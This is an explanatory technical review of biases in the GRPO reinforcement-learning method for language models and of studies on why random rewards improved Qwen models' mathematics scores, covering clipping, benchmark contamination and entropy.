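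Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of equal length, so the division doesn't affect the balance between texts. A published formula therefore can't rule out this bias in a particular run. For example, Li and colleagues print a version of GRPO without the division. This makes the reward model the more likely cause of their longer answers, but their code may differ from the printed formula.

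### How the standard deviation reweights questions

The division by the standard deviation changes how much each question contributes to training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and compare two groups of eight answers:

| Correct answers | Correct answer's advantage, before and after division | Wrong answer's advantage, before and after division | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
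| 4 of 8 | +0.50, +1.00 | −0.50, −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125, +0.38 | −0.875, −2.65 | 3.02 |

The division multiplies the advantages in the easier group by 3.02 and those in the balanced group by 2, so the easier question's relative weight rises by about half. A correct answer in the easier group still has an advantage of only 0.38, compared with 1 in the balanced group. A group with one correct answer out of eight has the same multiplier of 3.02, so the division raises the weight of very hard questions as much as that of very easy ones.

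In large groups, the multiplier for a question with success rate $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO in effect maximizes the average of that quantity instead of the average success rate. Raising a question's success rate from 90% to 100% counts about 3.2 times as much as raising another's from 50% to 60%, although both changes add the same amount to the average success rate.

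Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, measured how the updates were distributed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Under GRPO, 36.4% of the total went to questions that the model already answered correctly at least 90% of the time. Their alternative replaces the standardized rewards with weights proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is an adjustable setting. This reduced the share to 10.0%, and accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.8%. On two other sets of problems, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

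These shares are only a rough guide, because they also depend on how many questions fall into each range as the model improves. The alternative also weights questions by difficulty. With the setting that Hernandez and colleagues used on GSM8K, it gives the most weight to hard questions. A developer may want that, but it also departs from maximizing average accuracy.

### Removing the divisions

Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions. The advantage becomes $R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)$, and the sum over tokens is either left undivided or divided by a constant, such as the maximum response length. Each token of a wrong answer then receives the same penalty whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000.

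Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the same mathematics questions and a program that checked the answers. Responses grew longer under both methods as the rewards improved. After the improvement slowed, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Results were similar on a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining.

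This test held the data fixed, so it is good evidence that the formula contributes to the extra length. The formula isn't the only cause, since answers also grew at first without the divisions. Some of that growth may be useful, because longer reasoning can help a model solve problems. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, so the comparison does not show how much each one contributed, although only the division by length has an obvious connection with longer answers.

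Later comparisons found that removing the length bias had little effect on accuracy. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. Removing the bias changed accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 34.01% to 33.65% for the model trained on correct answers, and from 34.95% to 33.18% for the model trained on wrong ones. The bias should be especially harmful in the 'wrong answers' case, because dividing by response length then always favours longer responses.

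Mu and colleagues also tested the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, which should lower a model's score more if its answers have become too long. For the model trained on wrong answers, the limit lowered the AIME 2024 score by 5.26 percentage points with the length bias and 4.90 points without it. The 0.36-point difference is in the expected direction but very small. The model had already learned to reason at length before this training, and the researchers capped its training responses at 8,192 tokens, so the division may have had little room to make its answers longer.

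*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reported average accuracies of 34.24% for GRPO and 34.23% for Dr. GRPO on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 42.80% and 42.51% on one with 3 billion. These results agree with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that Dr. GRPO made answers shorter rather than better. Its main benefit for developers is therefore lower computing cost.

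Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen answers. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, its average answer length on AIME 2024 fell from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the average rose from 3,994 to 5,006.

### Why mixed groups misstate difficulty

A group in which every answer earns the same reward provides no training signal in GRPO, because all the advantages are zero. Such groups are common. Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets, and only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. Developers often discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

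*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) shows that the groups that remain give a biased estimate of a question's difficulty. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time. All eight sampled answers are wrong with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. Every correct answer falls in the other 57% of groups, so their average success rate is 0.10/0.57, or about 17.6%. Groups with eight correct answers are too rare to matter here. Every group that remains overstates the true rate, since one correct answer out of eight is already 12.5%.

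GRPO subtracts this inflated average from the reward, so correct answers get too little credit. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, a correct answer to this question should have an advantage of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. On average, 0.7 of the other seven answers in its group are also correct, so the group's average success rate is 1.7/8, or 21%, and the correct answer's advantage is only 0.79. Wrong answers in the remaining groups get an average advantage of −0.17 instead of −0.10. For a question with a 90% success rate, correct answers get too much credit and wrong answers get too small a penalty.

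Yang and colleagues argue that training therefore learns too little from hard questions and too much from easy ones, but this doesn't follow from the calculation alone. A group with identical rewards contributes nothing to the update, whether or not the developer discards it. Averaged over all the groups sampled for a question, including those with identical rewards, the update has the right direction and seven eighths of the right size, however hard the question is. A slightly larger step size makes up the difference. Liu and colleagues note that subtracting the group average is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a standard unbiased method that compares each answer with the average of the others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group average is unbiased when every group is included, and limit their theorem to groups with mixed rewards.

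Their correction keeps a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate and compares each group with it. If a group does worse, the method increases the advantages of its correct answers and reduces the penalties on its wrong ones. If the group does better, the method does the reverse. The change grows with the difference. For example, if the running estimate is 50% and one answer in eight is correct, the difference is 0.375. The method multiplies the correct answer's advantage by $e^{0.375}$, or 1.45, and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.69, apart from a constant that applies to both.

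With this correction, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On one benchmark, the smaller model improved by 3.4 percentage points on the hardest problems and changed little on the others. The corrected models also wrote longer answers.

The gains show that extra weight on correct answers to hard questions helped these models. They are weaker evidence that the estimation bias had limited the models' performance, because the correction doesn't calculate that bias. According to the theorem, the bias is zero for a question with a 50% success rate, yet the method would still adjust that question's advantages if the running estimate were 80%.

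### Lucky guesses

Giving more weight to rare correct answers is a mistake if the policy reached them by guessing. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues drew attention to this problem in GRPO. When a group contains $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong answers, the advantage of each correct answer is

$$A^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+}.$$

In a group of 16, a single correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87, while each correct answer in an evenly divided group has an advantage of 1. The formula ignores how the policy reached the answer. Suppose a policy solves a four-option question by reasoning 10% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. It is then correct 32.5% of the time, with 22.5 percentage points coming from guesses, so more than two thirds of the correct answers that training reinforces are guesses.

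Wang and colleagues found that guessing can also succeed on questions without listed options. In a widely used set of about 7,400 mathematics problems, 56% have answers from a limited range, such as small whole numbers. A policy that always answered "2" would be right 2.69% of the time. The share of problems with a limited range of answers is highest among the easiest problems, which a policy is most likely to get right early in training.

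Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same advantage, $c$, and every wrong answer $-c\,n^+/n^-$, so that the advantages still add up to zero. A correct answer therefore gets the same credit whether it is the only correct one among 16 or one of eight. The penalty for a wrong answer, however, still depends on how many answers are wrong. Applied within a group, the formula would give a lone wrong answer among 16 an advantage of $-15c$.

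SignBalance raised the average accuracy of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.24% to 36.61%. The gain came mainly from four benchmarks with a limited set of possible answers, where the average rose from 38.5% to 43.1%. On MATH-500, a set of problems with open answers, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the average over a different set of benchmarks rose from 42.80% to 43.78%.

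Other results from the same experiments cast doubt on whether exaggerated credit for rare guesses explains these gains. Dr. GRPO also reduces that credit, because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A lone correct answer among 16 gets 1.9 times the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly divided group, compared with 3.87 times under GRPO. But Dr. GRPO averaged 38.6% on the four benchmarks with limited answers, almost the same as GRPO. DAPO, a variant that mainly changes the clipping and the choice of samples, averaged 42.8%, nearly as much as SignBalance.

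SignBalance and the correction by Yang and colleagues also have opposite effects, since one reduces the credit for rare correct answers and the other increases it. Both outperformed GRPO in their developers' tests. Those tests used different models and benchmarks, and guessing is a greater problem when there are only four options, so each method may suit the tasks it was tested on. But higher accuracy after a change to the formula is not enough to confirm the bias that the change was meant to correct.

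## Random rewards that improved a model's mathematics scores

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy even when the reward is unrelated to whether its answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, on competition problems. In one run they ignored its answers and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. After 300 steps, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had risen by 21.4 percentage points from a starting level of 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Other faulty rewards also worked:

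| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, only on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same training seldom helped models from other families. With random rewards, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

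### Why random rewards make a sharp test

A random reward carries no information about correctness, whereas a reward for wrong answers still carries some. To earn a reward for a wrong answer, a response must contain a readable answer, and many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when rewards are random it penalizes the responses that receive no reward. If 10 of 16 responses are correct and each response has a 50% chance of a reward, then on average five correct responses are rewarded and five are penalized, and the effects cancel. Random rewards therefore don't raise scores just because most of the rewarded answers are correct. Any consistent improvement must come from the update rule, the starting model or the prompts.

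The probability of a reward had little effect on how much scores improved. Shao and colleagues found gains of 15 to 20 points with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, though the speed of improvement varied. At 0.001, a group of 16 responses contains a rewarded one only 1.6% of the time, so on average one prompt in each batch of 64 affected the model. But with a probability of zero, every advantage was zero and the model did not change.

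### How clipping could favour existing habits

Shao and colleagues suspect that the cause is clipping, GRPO's limit on each update. In their experiment, the policy wrote 1,024 responses at a time and learned from them in eight updates of 128 responses each. During the first update, the policy is still the one that wrote the responses. By the later updates it has changed, and GRPO measures the change for each token by the ratio $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ of its new probability to its old one. For a token with advantage $A$, training maximizes

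$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \epsilon = 0.2,$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. If the advantage is positive, the expression stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, so the update no longer raises the token's probability. If the advantage is negative, the update stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping never blocks a push back towards the old probability.

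Suppose that random advantages are +1 and −1 equally often. The average push on a token then depends on how far it has already moved:

| Ratio to old probability | Push when $A = +1$ | Push when $A = -1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

So although the advantages average to zero, the updates do not. Outside the limits, they pull a token back towards its old probability.

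This pull affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so once its probability rises above 0.024, updates can only lower it. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability exceeds 1, this token never reaches its upper limit, and clipping can only pull it up after a fall. Over many updates, this could shift probability towards what the model already tends to write.

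Shao and colleagues tested the idea by turning clipping off in three ways. Accuracy and the average probability of the tokens in the model's responses both rose during training with clipping. Without it, the average probability stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not improve on average.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Two of the three methods made only one update per batch, so those models had an eighth as many updates. The third deleted the limit from the code, which made the results vary so much between random seeds that some runs reached high accuracy anyway. The first version of the study, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work, while the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

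### The habit of reasoning in code

If clipping strengthens a model's existing habits, it should help only when those habits are good. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Of these answers, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

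If accuracy had stayed the same for each kind of answer, this shift would have raised the total to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. This calculation assumes that the model had not been choosing code for easier problems. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of code more directly, without any training, by making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

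Other models also fit this account. OLMo2-7B never wrote code before training, so training had no such habit to strengthen. Its instruction-tuned version wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

Code does not fully explain the improvement. Rewarding wrong answers only if they contained no Python raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score as much as rewarding them without that condition. Rewarding answers just for avoiding repetition also helped.

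Putting a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text before each problem helped nearly as much as random rewards. Shao and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training. They note that not every irrelevant text helps, but the result suggests that the model could already do much better than its starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

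### Was the benchmark in the training data?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that random rewards help Qwen models recall benchmark problems they saw in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
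| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's scores fell to nearly zero on the two newest benchmarks, which is strong evidence that its training data included many of the older problems.

Shao and colleagues report that random rewards raised scores on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the gains from faulty rewards largely vanished. Each test has only 30 questions, so small differences in score mean little.

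Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations so that Qwen could not recall the answers from its training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come mainly from contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data.

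However, their comparison changes the type of problem as well as the contamination. A long calculation with an answer such as 8586.00036544592 differs from a typical competition problem, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. They also found that Qwen scores much better without the chat template, the standard formatting that marks a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to the score it could already reach without the template. That part of the gain could occur even on problems the model had never seen.

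Contamination also doesn't explain why random rewards would make a model recall more answers. It could work together with clipping if the model already tends to write memorized solutions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the recall to particular layers of contaminated Qwen models. But its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that the improvement came from memory.

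### Is clipping strong enough?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping is too weak to teach the model anything. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that, with typical settings, the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper clipping limit.

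This calculation is inconclusive because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part pushes in different directions and averages to zero, so a much smaller push in a consistent direction could have more influence over hundreds of updates.

The training runs by Chen and colleagues are a more serious challenge. They used the original experiment's settings except for the prompt, which told the model to put its final answer in a box. Accuracy fell in some runs with clipping and often rose in runs without it. Stricter clipping limits of 0.1 and 0.15 gave similar results, and the successful runs reached about 70% accuracy whatever the limit.

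Clipping consistently affected the entropy of the policy's responses, which fell throughout training with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues explain the rise using the example of a policy that chooses between two responses. Unclipped random updates tend to make this policy more one-sided if the likelier response has a probability below 82.4%, and less one-sided, raising entropy, if the probability is above that. By a related measure, Qwen's responses were skewed enough for entropy to rise on 358 of 500 training questions.

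Lower entropy did not reliably improve accuracy. Some models became more accurate while their entropy rose, and when Qwen trained on harder problems, its entropy fell without a meaningful gain in accuracy. Clipping can therefore concentrate a policy's probability on fewer responses, but whether this improves accuracy depends on whether those responses are correct.

### Stronger models and other families

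Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, random rewards cause an average loss of

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

in the total advantage that correct responses should receive, before the division by the standard deviation. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Strong models therefore lose less.

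The formula explains why random rewards might do less harm to a strong model, but not why they would improve it. Under random rewards, correct responses receive an average total advantage of zero, however many there are. A strong model loses less advantage when random rewards replace correct ones only because correct rewards would have given it a weaker signal. The loss is 1.75 for a model with 14 correct responses out of 16, and also for one with only two.

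The evidence from other model families is also weaker than it first appears. Random rewards improved QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But QwQ comes from the team that makes Qwen, and Chen and colleagues say that the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not improve in the same way in their tests, so contamination alone is probably not enough to produce the gain.

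Some attempts to reproduce the original result have failed. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Those runs used a different training set, a 1,024-token limit on responses, a fifth of the original step size, and half the original batch size. The failure shows that the effect is fragile, but with so many differences, it is hard to tell why the attempt failed.

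### The same responses and rewards, but a different model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the starting model from the effect of the responses it learns from. They used two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after five billion more tokens of mid-training on more carefully chosen text. Each version wrote a set of responses, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both versions on both sets and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

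| Source of responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain over 16 runs (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the gains can't depend only on the quality of the responses, as they would have to under Chen and colleagues' account. The gains on new problems also show that improvement doesn't require contamination with test questions.

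A developer would need the correct answers to know which run to keep, so the average across runs is a fairer measure than the best run, but it also depends on a few lucky runs. When the later version trained on its own fresh responses, it gained 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three had an average gain of more than 10 points. A model that starts at 13.5% can gain far more than it can lose, so large random changes could produce a positive average even if training did not systematically favour better answers.

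In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One OLMo version's accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompts kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. When the prompts contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Since the model had no real problems to learn from in either case, it must have improved by using existing skills more reliably, perhaps just by following the requested format.

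### The experiment still missing

Gupta and Joshi (2026) review the competing explanations in *Checking the Checkers* and consider the question open. The evidence now favours a combination of causes. Random rewards can make a model use abilities it already has, and they raise scores most when its default behaviour falls well short of those abilities. Contamination probably accounts for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but not for OLMo's gains on new problems. Clipping clearly affects entropy, but it is unresolved whether it also causes the average gain in accuracy, because the two groups that removed it got opposite results.

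A decisive test would change only how clipping treats common and rare tokens, for example by limiting changes in a token's odds instead of its probability. A token at 0.85 would then have an upper limit of about 0.87, which it could reach, while the limits for a token at 0.02 would barely change. This would keep the stabilizing effect of clipping but remove most of the advantage it gives to common tokens. Researchers could compare this version with ordinary clipping on newly generated problems, using the same number of updates, dozens of random seeds and the best available prompt as the baseline. Clipping bias would be the likely cause if the average gain disappeared under the new limits, but a gain that remained would need another explanation.
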